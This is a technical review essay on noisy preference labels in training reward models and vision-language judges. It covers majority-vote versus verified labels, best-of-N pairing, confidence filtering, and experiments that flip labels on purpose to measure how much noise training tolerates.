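In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues at Meta and the University of Washington trained a judge for answers about images. The judge did better with labels from a model's own majority vote than with labels checked against known answers. Wrong labels should produce a worse judge than correct ones if everything else is the same, but the two sets of training pairs also differed in size and content, so the labels may not be the reason for the result.

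The judge started as Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, an open model that reads images and text. The same model wrote the answers to about 100,000 prompts from a public collection. For captions and other long answers, it changed one or two details to make a worse version. The comparison of majority and verified answers concerns questions with short answers, such as multiple choice and counting, where an altered answer is often too obviously wrong to be very useful for training the judge.

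### Two ways to pick the chosen answer

In the majority-vote version, the model answers each question 16 times. The most common answer becomes the chosen one if at least five of the 16 are identical, and a random different answer becomes the rejected one. In the verified version, the chosen answer matches the dataset's answer and the rejected one doesn't, so the labels are right unless the dataset is wrong.

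A majority label is right only if the model's most common answer is right. Suppose a photo shows seven birds, and of the model's 16 answers, 8 are "six", 5 are "seven" and 3 are "eight". "Six" becomes the chosen answer. If the rejected answer is picked at random from the other 8, it has a 5 in 8 chance of being "seven", which makes a reversed pair. Otherwise it is "eight", so both answers are wrong and the pair is ambiguous.

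Sampling more answers doesn't solve this, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. For a question with two possible answers, let ρ be the probability that a single answer is right. The chance that a vote of m answers misses the model's more likely answer is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²),

which shrinks quickly as m grows. But if ρ is below 1/2, the more likely answer is the wrong one, and extra votes make it more certain to win. With ρ = 0.4, the label is wrong 60% of the time with one answer, 79% with 15 and 98% with 101.

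The five-vote minimum is a weak safeguard, because if a model guesses at random among four options, at least one option still gets five or more of the 16 votes 98.5% of the time. The label would then be right in 25% of the pairs and reversed in 25%, and both answers would be wrong in the other 50%.

Lin, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the majority answer may be wrong, especially where the model struggles, but they don't report how often it was. They had the correct answers, so they could have measured this. Without that figure, the experiment can't show how much label noise the judge tolerated.

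### How large the gain was

Scores with majority-vote pairs were on average 8.6% higher on the reasoning part of VL-RewardBench and 9.5% higher on the visual questions in Multimodal RewardBench. Both benchmarks test how well models judge answers about images. The paper doesn't specify whether these are relative gains or percentage points, but the scores of its main judge, which used majority votes, give some indication of which.

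| Judge | VL-RewardBench: reasoning | Multimodal RewardBench: visual questions | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.9% | 56.5% | 51.7% | 31.7% |
| Round 1 | 59.6% | 65.1% | 50.0% | 28.9% |
| Round 2 | 58.0% | 69.3% | 51.3% | 30.4% |
| Round 3 | 61.2% | 70.1% | 54.3% | 30.7% |
| Round 4 | 59.6% | 68.9% | 53.1% | 32.9% |

The reported gains, including the 8.6% on reasoning, are probably relative. The four trained judges average 59.6% on VL-RewardBench reasoning, so if 8.6% meant percentage points, training on verified answers would have given an average of 51.0%, well below the untrained model. Yet Lin, Hu and colleagues write that verified answers improved the judge. Relative gains would be about 5 points on reasoning and 6 on visual questions, if the comparison used the main judge's scores.

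Even this reading has a problem, because a relative gain of 8.6% puts the judge trained on verified answers at 54.9%, exactly the untrained model's score. The paper also gives 8.6% as the final judge's relative gain over the untrained model, so one of the two figures may use the wrong baseline.

The reasoning result is weak in any case. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) includes only 318 reasoning pairs, so a 5-point difference is about 15 pairs. If the two judges' errors were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be roughly plus or minus 8 points. The test procedure also matters. Li, Wei and colleagues scored the same untrained Llama model at 56.6%, taking the majority of five judgments in shuffled order.

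The visual questions are better evidence because there are 1,200 of them and the corresponding interval is about 4 points. They also closely resemble the training pairs. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) paired each correct short answer with an incorrect option or number.

### More pairs, and where they came from

The same position-swap check filtered both kinds of pair, keeping a pair only if both verdicts matched the label. As in the Self-Taught Evaluator, the judge learned over several rounds from its own judgments that passed. More majority-vote pairs than verified pairs passed, and Lin, Hu and colleagues see this extra data as one reason for the better scores.

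The extra pairs could easily be the wrong ones, because the judge starts as the same model that wrote the answers. A model that usually wrongly counts six birds will probably also prefer "six" when it judges. The filter would then keep the wrong majority label and discard the correct verified one.

To see how this could inflate the training set, suppose the model's usual answer is right on 600 of 1,000 questions. Each usual answer is paired with an alternative, and the alternatives are right on the other 400. Suppose also that the judge prefers the usual answer in both orders on 40% of the pairs and the alternative in both orders on 10%.

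| | Pairs kept | Correctly labeled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 400 | 240 | 160 |
| Verified labels | 280 | 280 | 0 |

The majority set is 43% larger but contains fewer correct labels. Its reversed pairs may do less damage than random flips because they repeat a preference the judge already has. They could even help if they teach the judge to give the same verdict in both orders, although the experiment doesn't test this.

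Lin, Hu and colleagues also cut the majority-vote set to the size of the verified set in each round. The judge's scores fell but stayed above those from training on verified answers, so quantity explains only part of the gain. In another test, requiring three identical answers instead of five produced more pairs but similar final scores, which suggests that more data has limited value.

The two sets are the same size but differ in more than their labels. A verified pair can use a correct answer that appeared once in 16 attempts, while a majority-vote pair needs an answer that appeared at least five times. The majority set therefore has a larger share of questions that the model answers consistently, which may be easier to learn from, as RankJudge's easier pairs were. A cleaner test would change only the labels, as RLCD's relabeling experiment did.

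*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) shows the tradeoff between quantity and accuracy more clearly. The researchers used majority votes to train a model to solve math problems. They varied the share of votes that the chosen answer needed, then checked the pairs against the known solutions. They report the accuracy of the chosen answers minus that of the rejected ones. This difference equals the share of correctly labeled pairs minus the share of reversed pairs, so it limits how large the reversed share can be.

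| Votes needed | Pairs | Chosen minus rejected accuracy | Reversed pairs, at most | Test accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 points | 41% | 15.4% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 points | 28% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57 points | 22% | 17.4% |
| 70% | 700 | 68 points | 16% | 14.8% |

The model solved 14.5% of the test problems before training. Dropping almost three-quarters of the pairs helped because the remaining labels were much more accurate. Raising the requirement again made the labels even more accurate, but the model learned almost nothing from the 700 remaining pairs.

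### Correct verdicts with bad reasons

Lin, Hu and colleagues also suggest that verified labels are less useful than they seem, because a judge can reach the correct verdict through bad reasoning. In their example, one answer copies a long number from an image with an extra zero, while the better answer also describes the purple, pixelated font. The judge picks the better answer for its extra detail and never mentions the extra zero. The filter keeps this judgment, so the next judge learns to reward detail. Reversing the order of the answers doesn't help, because the judge can prefer the more detailed one in either position.

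Judges of text often reach correct verdicts through reasoning that does not match a reference explanation. In *R-Align* (2026), Lai, Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare the two. For an 8B model, the reasoning behind 25–46% of correct verdicts did not match, depending on the benchmark. The range was 26–47% after training that rewarded only correct verdicts, and 22–35% after training that also rewarded the reasoning, with almost the same verdict accuracy. These are machine estimates, and Gemini also wrote the references. In a similar comparison, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found that rewarding both reasoning and verdict produced better judges than rewarding the verdict alone.

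A chosen response can also contain bad reasoning even when its final answer has been verified. For the knowledge and math parts of their benchmark, Yasunaga and colleagues asked experts to examine responses with the right final answer. They discarded 40% of the samples because the reasoning was flawed.

None of this explains why majority votes would do better, since their pairs pass through the same filter. Lin, Hu and colleagues hypothesize that judging many varied pairs correctly requires more robust reasoning. But the filter checks each pair separately, however it was labeled.

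A narrower version is more plausible. If the model rarely gives the correct answer, a judge that picks it may be relying on luck or style, so verified pairs could add more badly reasoned judgments to the training data. But majority-vote pairs would add wrong judgments on the same questions, and it isn't obvious which would do more harm.

### What the rise from 19% to 43% means

The filter kept 19% of the pairs when the judge was untrained and 43% by the fourth round. Lin, Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to better judging. It could also mean that the judge had become more consistent, or that it agreed more often with labels based on its own model's answers.

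The percentage of pairs kept is a weak measure of accuracy. With one verdict per order, a judge that always picks the first answer would keep no pairs. One that guesses each time would keep 25%, and one that guesses but sticks to its choice when the order changes would keep 50%. Retention could therefore rise from 19% to 43% without accuracy improving. The starting figure is below 25%, which suggests that the untrained judge depended heavily on position.

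Accuracy on the visual questions rose by 12 points when measured against labels the model did not produce, so some of the improvement was real. But the average across Multimodal RewardBench rose only from 49.9% to 53.9%, while retention more than doubled.

Training can keep making a model's answers more consistent after the majority vote has stopped improving. In the math experiments of Prasad and colleagues, a second round of training raised the accuracy of single answers on grade-school problems from 61.0% to 63.9%, while the accuracy of an eight-answer majority vote went from 71.5% to 71.1%.

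*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes a way to detect this by comparing the average reward for matching the majority answer with the average reward for being correct. A divergence suggests that the model is learning to match the majority rather than to answer correctly. A similar check for the vision judge would track retention separately for pairs with correct and incorrect majority answers. If the judge is improving, retention should rise mainly among pairs with correct majority answers.

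Lin, Hu and colleagues compared the judge's early and late reasoning by hand on 20 examples, without knowing which was which. They preferred the later reasoning in 55% of cases and the earlier in 10%. In a printed example about a red bus, the first-round judge accepted one caption's false claim that the bus was blue, but still chose the correct caption because of its detail. By the third round, the judge identified the color as an error.

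A split of 11 to 2 is unlikely to be due to chance, although the 95% interval around the 55% runs from about 34% to 74%. The check suggests that reasoning improved over the rounds. It doesn't compare majority-vote training with verified-answer training or measure whether the labels were right.

### How far the result extends

The comparison covers one 11B model and one category from each of two benchmarks. Even when trained on majority votes, the judge gained only 1.4 points on Multimodal RewardBench's reasoning category.

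Safety scores stayed near 32%, well below chance. Half of the safety pairs test for bias, for instance by asking whether a person in a photo is rich or poor. The correct answer is "unclear", but in tests by Yasunaga and colleagues, the untrained model chose the unbiased answer only 21% of the time. Lin, Hu and colleagues attribute the lack of progress to training data that didn't include biased or toxic answers. Majority voting would be a poor way to add such examples, because a model that usually guesses "rich" would mark "unclear" as the worse answer.

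Studies that train models to answer questions rather than judge answers have not found the same advantage for majority votes. After two rounds, Prasad and colleagues' model solved 63.9% of grade-school problems with majority labels and 64.3% with verified ones. *Better, Faster* (2026) also reports slightly worse results with majority answers. In *MILES* (2026), which builds a memory of reasoning steps, removing the wrong answers lowered accuracy slightly but not significantly, probably because fewer examples remained.

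Prasad and colleagues got their best accuracy in the grade-school experiment, 66.6%, by keeping the verified pairs and adding majority-vote pairs for new problems without known answers. Lin, Hu and colleagues did not report a combination like this for their judge.

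## Filtering pairs by a model's confidence

Rejection sampling and the position-swap check use only whether a judge's verdict matches the label, but a model's confidence provides more information. *CAMEL* (2026) measures a judge's confidence by how much more probable the judge makes one verdict than the other. On the training pairs, accuracy rose sharply with confidence, and most errors came from low-confidence verdicts. Developers can also use a reward model's margin as a measure of confidence, keeping the pairs with large margins and dropping or relabeling the rest.

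### The best and worst of 64 answers

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) uses a preference model to select which answers to pair. The base preference model is first trained on human comparisons. A language model then writes N answers to a new prompt, usually 64, and the base model picks the best as the chosen answer and the worst as the rejected one. The language model isn't asked to write a worse answer, so these are not constructed pairs in the strict sense. Their labels depend entirely on the base model's ranking.

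Pace and colleagues use a knockout tournament to find the best and worst of 64 answers, with the base model judging two answers at a time. The model first judges 32 random pairs. It then compares winners with winners until one best answer is left, and losers with losers until one worst answer is left. This takes 94 judgments, while comparing every pair would take 2,016. They then train a new reward model on equal parts of human pairs and best-worst pairs.

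A larger N makes the label safer because the best and worst of a large sample are usually far apart, so the base model has to be badly wrong to reverse them. The simplified model behind RLCD gives a sense of the effect. If true quality and the base model's error both have a standard deviation of 1, the label is right about this often:

| Answers sampled (N) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
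| Correct labels | 75% | 89% | 96% | 99% | 99.9% |

Pace and colleagues prove more generally that if the base model's predicted probability is never off by more than ε, a best-worst pair has the right label with probability at least 1 − 2ε as N grows. One ε allows for the model overrating the pair it picked, and the other for it underrating the pair it should have picked. The proof also assumes that every prompt has two possible answers, one of which is indisputably better. If all 64 answers are reasonable names for a grey cat, even the best and worst form an ambiguous pair.

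The table shows their results for summaries of Reddit posts. Accuracy is agreement with held-out human preferences. The win rate is how often the reward model's top-scored answer out of 64 beats an ordinary answer, according to a separate model trained on human preferences.

| Training data | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus N = 2 pairs | 70.2% | 85.0% |
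| Plus best of 64 against a random answer | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best of 64 against worst of 64 | 72.5% | 90.4% |

With N = 2, the extra pairs made the reward model slightly worse than training on human pairs alone. Pace and colleagues attribute this to wrong labels, and GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often as N grew, which supports their explanation. The new pairs also contain answers from the language model that the reward model will later grade. That could help by itself, but it wasn't enough to improve the reward model at N = 2.

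Label accuracy can't be the whole explanation, however. In the simplified model, about 91% of pairs made from the best answer and a random one are labeled correctly, compared with 75% at N = 2. Yet the best-versus-random pairs gave the lowest accuracy in the table, though they raised the win rate.

The gain also depended on the base model. Best-worst pairs added 1.6 points of accuracy to the base model trained on human labels, 1.3 to the one trained on RLAIF labels, and 0.8 to the weakest of the three, which was trained on RLCD pairs.

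### Adding a threshold

Pace and colleagues then filtered the best-worst pairs. They ranked the pairs by the base model's probability that the chosen answer is better and kept those above a cutoff selected on validation data. This improved accuracy and the quality of the reward model's top picks. Another filter, which dropped answers that the language model was unlikely to write, raised accuracy less but improved the top picks more.

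Stiennon and colleagues had found the opposite with human-labeled summaries, where filtering by confidence made the reward model worse. Pace and colleagues suggest this is because filtering shrinks a human dataset that is expensive to replace, and because a human label on a close pair may still be informative, since people are a better guide to human preferences than the base model.

The second reason matters for constructed pairs, whose labels also come from outside the filtering model. Suppose the construction gets 90% of labels right, and a well-calibrated model, with independent errors, gives the chosen answer a probability p of being better. The label is then right with probability

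0.9p/(0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)).

For a constructed pair, p = 0.5 means that the model favors neither answer, but the label is still right 90% of the time. The label's chance of being right falls to 50% only at p = 0.1. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore discard many correctly labeled constructed pairs. If the model labeled the pair itself, p = 0.5 means that the label has a 50% chance of being right, so dropping the pair loses little.

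### Ten reward models and the labels they reject

Reward models can also look for errors in labels they have trained on. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's human-labeled conversations, changing only the order of the training pairs. They define a pair's preference strength as its average margin across the models,

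s = (1/10)·Σ [r_m(x, y_w) − r_m(x, y_l)],

where r_m is the score from model m. A negative strength means that the models, on average, prefer the rejected answer. About 25% of the training pairs had one, even though the models had trained on those very labels.

In one pair with a strength near zero, a user wants help planning a running routine. One answer asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program. In a pair with a strength of 9.16, the chosen answer refuses to give out a singer's home address and the rejected answer provides one.

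GPT-4 relabeled the validation pairs as a check. It agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength, 54.4% of those with a strength near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. These are machine estimates of label accuracy, but they are consistent with the lowest group being mostly reversed, the middle group mostly ambiguous, and the highest group mostly correct.

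Wang and colleagues also split the training data into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the lowest 20% of pairs did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next 20% did about as well as chance. The remaining pairs produced useful models, although the strongest tenth did not produce the best one. When they reversed the labels of the lowest 20% (label flipping), those pairs produced useful models too.

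Correct labels could also produce this result, so it doesn't prove that the labels were wrong. Suppose the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, and the ten models learn only to prefer longer answers. The other 20% of pairs will have a negative strength even though their labels are right. A model trained only on those pairs will prefer shorter answers and score 20% on validation pairs with the same mix. If their labels are flipped before training, the model will score 80%. GPT-4's disagreement with the labels is therefore better evidence that they are wrong than the success of flipping, although GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases.

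A less drastic option is a soft label, which replaces the usual training loss, −log P, with

−(1 − α)·log P − α·log(1 − P).

With α = 0.1, training stops widening the margin at 2.2, much as it did with RLAIF's probabilities. A wrong soft label still trains the model in the wrong direction, while flipping a label corrects it if it was wrong and adds an error if it was right. Wang and colleagues also found soft labels useful on the strongest pairs, where a model otherwise quickly learns superficial patterns.

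Ordinary training on the full dataset improved on the original validation set until about step 4,500 and then got worse, while its results on GPT-4's labels fluctuated. The two corrections, flipping labels and using soft labels, were both more stable and better overall. Chat models trained with the corrected reward models were clearly less harmful in GPT-4's judgment, with a smaller improvement in helpfulness.

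### Which errors a confidence filter can find

To test a filter properly, an experimenter has to know which labels are wrong. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, treated the scores of an 11B reward model as the truth and corrupted the labels in three ways:

- Random noise consists of random flips.
- Stochastic noise picks answer y₁ over y₂ with probability σ((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/γ), so close pairs get more wrong labels. A larger γ means more noise.
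- Gaussian noise adds a normally distributed error to each score before choosing the higher one, which imitates an imperfect reward model.

For summaries, γ = 0.9 gave 20% noise overall. At that setting, a pair gets the wrong label 44% of the time if its scores differ by 0.2, but only 3% of the time if they differ by 3.

Gao and colleagues then trained 770M models with DPO on summaries and helpful dialogue, and measured how often each beat its starting version. Below 30% noise, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The models still won more than half of the comparisons at 45% noise, but not at 50%, where the labels carry no information. The three types of noise did similar damage at equal rates.

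Gao and colleagues tested filtering on all three types of noise, keeping only pairs whose confidence, calculated from the score difference, was above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half the pairs but improved results on both tasks at every rate of stochastic and Gaussian noise. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and made results worse for all three types. Filtering never helped with random noise, because wrong labels were as common among the confident pairs as among the rest.

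The noise rate stayed the same, so the filter must have used only the size of the reward model's score difference and ignored whether its direction matched the label. The reward model defined the correct labels, so checking which answer it scored higher would have exposed every reversed label.

Preference strength also uses the direction, so it can find random flips. Suppose 20% of labels are randomly flipped and a reward model is right on 85% of pairs, with independent errors. Dropping every pair where the model contradicts the label reduces the noise to about 4%. It also removes 29% of the data, and about two in five of the discarded pairs had correct labels.

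Gao and colleagues' positive result is also a best case, because the filter used the true score differences, which an ordinary reward model has to estimate.

### Checking critiques against their verdicts

When a judge writes out its reasoning, a filter can also check whether the reasoning supports the verdict. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an 8B judge trained on 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets. For each example, a model wrote one critique arguing for the labeled judgment and another arguing for an incorrect judgment. Training used the first critique as the chosen response and the second as the rejected one.

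The developers found that 23.7% of the critiques written for rejected judgments did not match their verdict, compared with 0.8% of those written for chosen judgments. A model told to defend a wrong verdict may describe the better answer accurately and then pick the other one as the winner. The developers used a prompted model to find the inconsistent chosen critiques and removed them. In about 3,000 benchmark evaluations, the finished judge contradicted itself about 0.1% of the time.

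The check tests consistency, so a persuasive critique for the wrong verdict will pass, but the two rates still give a rough bound on label noise. If a critique for a wrong verdict fails the check about 24% of the time wherever it appears, a dataset with 10% wrong labels should have at least 2.4% mismatches among its chosen critiques. The observed 0.8% would put the noise rate at no more than about 3%. This estimate is probably too low, because real labeling errors tend to be plausible, which makes them easier for a model to defend than arbitrary wrong verdicts.

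The developers also tested a confidence-like filter on four of their largest datasets, using a reward model's scores to select examples. They compared each filtered set with a random set of the same size to separate the effects of quality and quantity. The filter helped a lot on some datasets and much less on others, so they chose a separate threshold for each.

### What the filters throw away

A confidence filter tends to discard hard pairs whether or not their labels are right, much as RankJudge's difficulty cut did. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) measured the harm from losing such pairs without any label noise. A known reward function picked the best of N answers and also defined the correct ranking, so every label was right. The study varied N instead of a confidence threshold, but both methods leave mainly pairs with a wide gap between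 the two answers.

Their analysis shows why a larger N both helps and hurts. In the version where the rejected answer is drawn independently, each additional sample adds about 0.59 to the learned margin between an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the median. A wider margin is easier to learn from a few pairs. But a larger N also leaves fewer pairs that compare two poor answers, because the chosen answer falls below the median in 25% of pairs when N = 2 and in only 0.4% when N = 8.

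In the synthetic experiment, a larger N was better when data were scarce. From 8,192 pairs upward, N = 2 matched or beat every larger N, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. With enough data, removing the close comparisons therefore reduced accuracy, and it removed no label errors.

The drawback was smaller with real prompts and answers from Llama-3.1-8B. A reward model trained on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, and N = 2 never overtook the larger values. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that the drawback was larger in the synthetic test because that test weighted every possible comparison equally. The N = 2 data needed only half as many generated answers, which matters when labels are cheap.

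Experiments that train chat models directly also suggest that moderate filtering is safer. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), performance fell sharply after discarding the 90% of pairs with the smallest score gaps. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* tested how many close pairs to move from DPO to plain imitation of the chosen answer. Moving about 10% of them gave a win rate of 14.4% on a chat benchmark that corrects for length, but moving about half gave only 3.8%. Imitation itself may have caused some of that loss.

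Some developers do the opposite and keep the hard pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) drops generated pairs when a baseline reward model already gives the label a probability of at least 0.8. This saves training effort but can concentrate wrong labels in the remaining pairs, as LLMBar's removal of easy pairs could.

*R3* (2025) combines the two approaches to filter training data for a judge. The first filter keeps the 14,000 of 20,000 examples on which the predicted score matches the label. The second drops those that a small model gets right in all five attempts, leaving about 4,000. Any wrong labels that pass the first filter are likely to pass the second. If 280 wrong labels passed both, their share would rise from 2% to 7%.

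### Errors the filtering model shares

A filter cannot remove errors its model makes confidently, and selecting extreme answers can make those errors more systematic. In the simplified model behind the first table, quality and error contribute equally to an answer's score. With N = 64, the chosen answer therefore has higher quality in 99.9% of pairs and a more favorable error in 99.9%. Adding a confidence threshold raises both percentages. If the base model overrates long answers, nearly every chosen answer will be both better and longer, and the new reward model can't learn from these pairs which difference produced the label.

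Pace and colleagues expected that a large enough N would eventually select for the base model's errors, but they saw no decline up to 64. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also trained chat models on the highest- and lowest-scored answers, but performance fluctuated or fell for most models as the number of samples grew, and one improved slightly before declining. Exaggerated scoring errors are one possible cause.

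A second source of confidence can expose some of these errors. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* that margins from a separate reward model and those implied by the chat model's own probabilities often give contradictory ratings of the same data. *Less is More* (2025) lowers a pair's priority if any source gives it a small margin. Like the single veto in SLVMEval, this rule can penalize many correct pairs.

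The ten models used to measure preference strength offer less protection because they learned from the same labels and are likely to repeat the same errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) selects 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million using two models, one trained on labels that language models assigned and the other only on pairs that people had verified.

Liu and colleagues also use low confidence to decide where more labels are needed. When their reward model gets a human-verified pair wrong, the system retrieves up to eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. When the model is right with 90% confidence, the system retrieves only one. Strong language models then label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labeled examples in the prompt.

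## Reversing labels on purpose: how much noise reward models and judges tolerate

Even strict filters miss some wrong labels and discard some good pairs. Whether strict filtering is worthwhile depends on how much damage the remaining errors do. Researchers measure this damage by reversing a known share of the labels, training on the altered data, and testing on unaltered pairs. They know how many errors they added, but the original labels usually contain some errors too.

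### Why accuracy can survive random flips

Let p be the probability that the first of two answers is truly better, and e the share of labels that an experimenter flips at random. The earlier formula for the chance that the label names the first answer can then be rewritten as

p′ = (1 − 2e)·p + e.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

p′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2).

When e is below 50%, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so p′ stays on the same side of one half as p. A model that learned the noisy probabilities perfectly would still rank every pair correctly, and accuracy depends only on the ranking.

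Flipping labels shrinks the margin. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, the ideal margin is the log-odds of the target probability p′, or ln(p′/(1 − p′)). If people prefer one answer 95% of the time and 30% of labels are flipped, the target falls from 0.95 to 0.68 and the ideal margin from 2.94 to 0.75.

| Flip rate | Target when p = 0.95 | Ideal margin | Noisy pairs worth one clean pair |
|---|---|---|---|
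| 0% | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 1.82 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.77 | 1.21 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.59 | 0.36 | 25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | no number is enough |

The last column shows how much more data a model needs to learn equally well when labels are randomly flipped. Flips multiply the preference's margin over chance by 1 − 2e, and sampling error falls with the square root of the number of pairs, so the model needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs. This approximation works best for close pairs.

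Some experiments replace labels with random ones instead of flipping them. A random label is right half the time, so replacing a share r of the labels flips only a share r/2 of the full set. Replacing 50% is equivalent to flipping 25%, and replacing all of them to flipping 50%.

Injected flips also combine with errors already in the data. If the original labels have random errors at rate e₁ and an experimenter flips a share e₂, the total noise rate is

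e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁e₂,

because some flips correct an existing error. A dataset with 20% noise has 38% after an experimenter flips 30% of its labels. An experiment that reports tolerance of 30% flips may therefore have tested a higher rate.

### Accuracy in reward models

The best-known estimate of this tolerance comes from Shen and colleagues, who trained four models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on each of four public datasets. Accuracy stayed largely intact until 30–40% of labels were flipped. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy.

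Those percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because random guessing would also keep most of the peak accuracy. If a model peaks at 70%, guessing gets 50%, which is 71% of the peak. Keeping 95.4% of the peak would mean an accuracy of 66.8% and preserve most of the model's advantage over chance, while keeping 78.9% would mean an accuracy of 55.2% and preserve only about a quarter of it.

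The base version of Llama-2-7B, trained on Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, had the lowest figure. The chat version kept 92.7% on the same data. Its developers had already trained the chat version on part of that dataset, so some of its apparent tolerance probably came from preferences learned earlier.

Random flips even improved the model's calibration. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels cut the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies from 0.183 to 0.086. Models trained on clean labels are often overconfident. Random flips counter this by keeping the margins from growing too large, because on average they affect the training loss in the same way as the soft labels described earlier, with α equal to the flip rate.

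*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) looks more closely at what accuracy misses. In one experiment, 50 people compared pairs of answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, and they noticed only 9% of the time. To see how such reversals might affect a reward model, Wu trained two models on 160,800 of Anthropic's pairs with different flip rates. The results below are for DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters.

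| Flip rate | Drop in accuracy | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points, to chance | 0.15 |

The small drops fit the idea that random flips mainly reduce the effective amount of data. By the formula above, 30% flips reduce 160,800 pairs to the equivalent of about 26,000, which is 2.6 halvings. The losses at 10%, 20% and 30% come to 1.4 to 1.7 points per halving. Shen and colleagues cite a similar figure for summaries, where doubling the data added about 1.1%. Because the last few doublings of a large dataset add little accuracy, it can absorb random flips better than a small one can.

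A model's verdicts can change on many pairs even when its accuracy barely does. With 10% of the training labels flipped, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by less than one point, but it ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. With 30% flipped, that share rose to 20.4%. Gains on some pairs offset losses on others, and two models trained on identical labels would probably also disagree on some pairs.

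### Smaller margins and longer answers

Wu estimates that the average margin halves when 16.3% of labels are flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B. DeBERTa's figure is close to the formula's prediction for clear preferences, which is about 15% at p = 0.95. For nearly even preferences, the formula predicts that the margin halves at 25%.

Flipping more than 25% of the labels should therefore shrink any ideal margin by at least half, so the figure for Gemma is puzzling. Wu's curve was fitted without measurements between 30% and 50%. The models also trained for only one pass through the data, so their margins may not have reached the ideal values.

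Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise, but Shen and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. On all four datasets, the base Llama-2-7B kept a smaller share of its peak accuracy than the models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters.

The growing correlation with length is more worrying than the smaller margins, because it means the reward model relies relatively more on superficial features as the labels become less informative. The increase from 0.16 to 0.29 is modest, however, and with 50% flips the correlation was 0.15, about the same as with the original labels. Wu also gives 0.39 for a model trained with 50% flips, but that is a rank correlation and isn't comparable with the other values.

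### Labels with seven levels

Random replacement works a little differently when labels also record how strong a preference is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the human labels in HelpSteer2, which run from −3 (significantly worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (significantly better). Its reward model learns which margins correspond to which levels of preference.

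They replaced some labels with a random choice among the seven levels. A replaced label that had favored one answer has a 3 in 7 chance of favoring the other and a 1 in 7 chance of becoming a tie. If a tie counts as half a reversal, replacing a share r of the labels is again equivalent to flipping r/2 of them. The table adds the expected shares of reversals and ties to their results.

| Labels replaced | Reversed | Turned into ties | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
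|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32.1% | 10.7% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 42.9% | 14.3% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Replacing half the labels with random ones lowered the model's score by 8.6 points on RewardBench and 2.5 on RM-Bench. Even then, only about a fifth of all the labels favored the wrong answer.

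Afsharrad and colleagues also moved labels up or down by one level. When they did this to every label, RewardBench accuracy was 84.6%, slightly above the original result. A one-level shift can turn "slightly better" into a tie but can never reverse a preference. The experiment therefore shows that the model tolerates errors in the strength of a preference, but reveals little about errors in its direction.

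The shifts also give a rough idea of how much accuracy varies randomly between training runs. Accuracy was 80.8% with 75% of labels shifted and 84.6% with all of them shifted, although more shifting shouldn't help. The 3.9-point drop at 25% random replacement could therefore be partly due to chance.

### A test on generated data

These datasets use labels from people or from models that compared finished answers. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, reversed labels that came from how the data was constructed. Their model is an embedding model, not a reward model or a judge. It represents each text as a list of numbers, and they wanted statements that the same person would support to have similar numbers.

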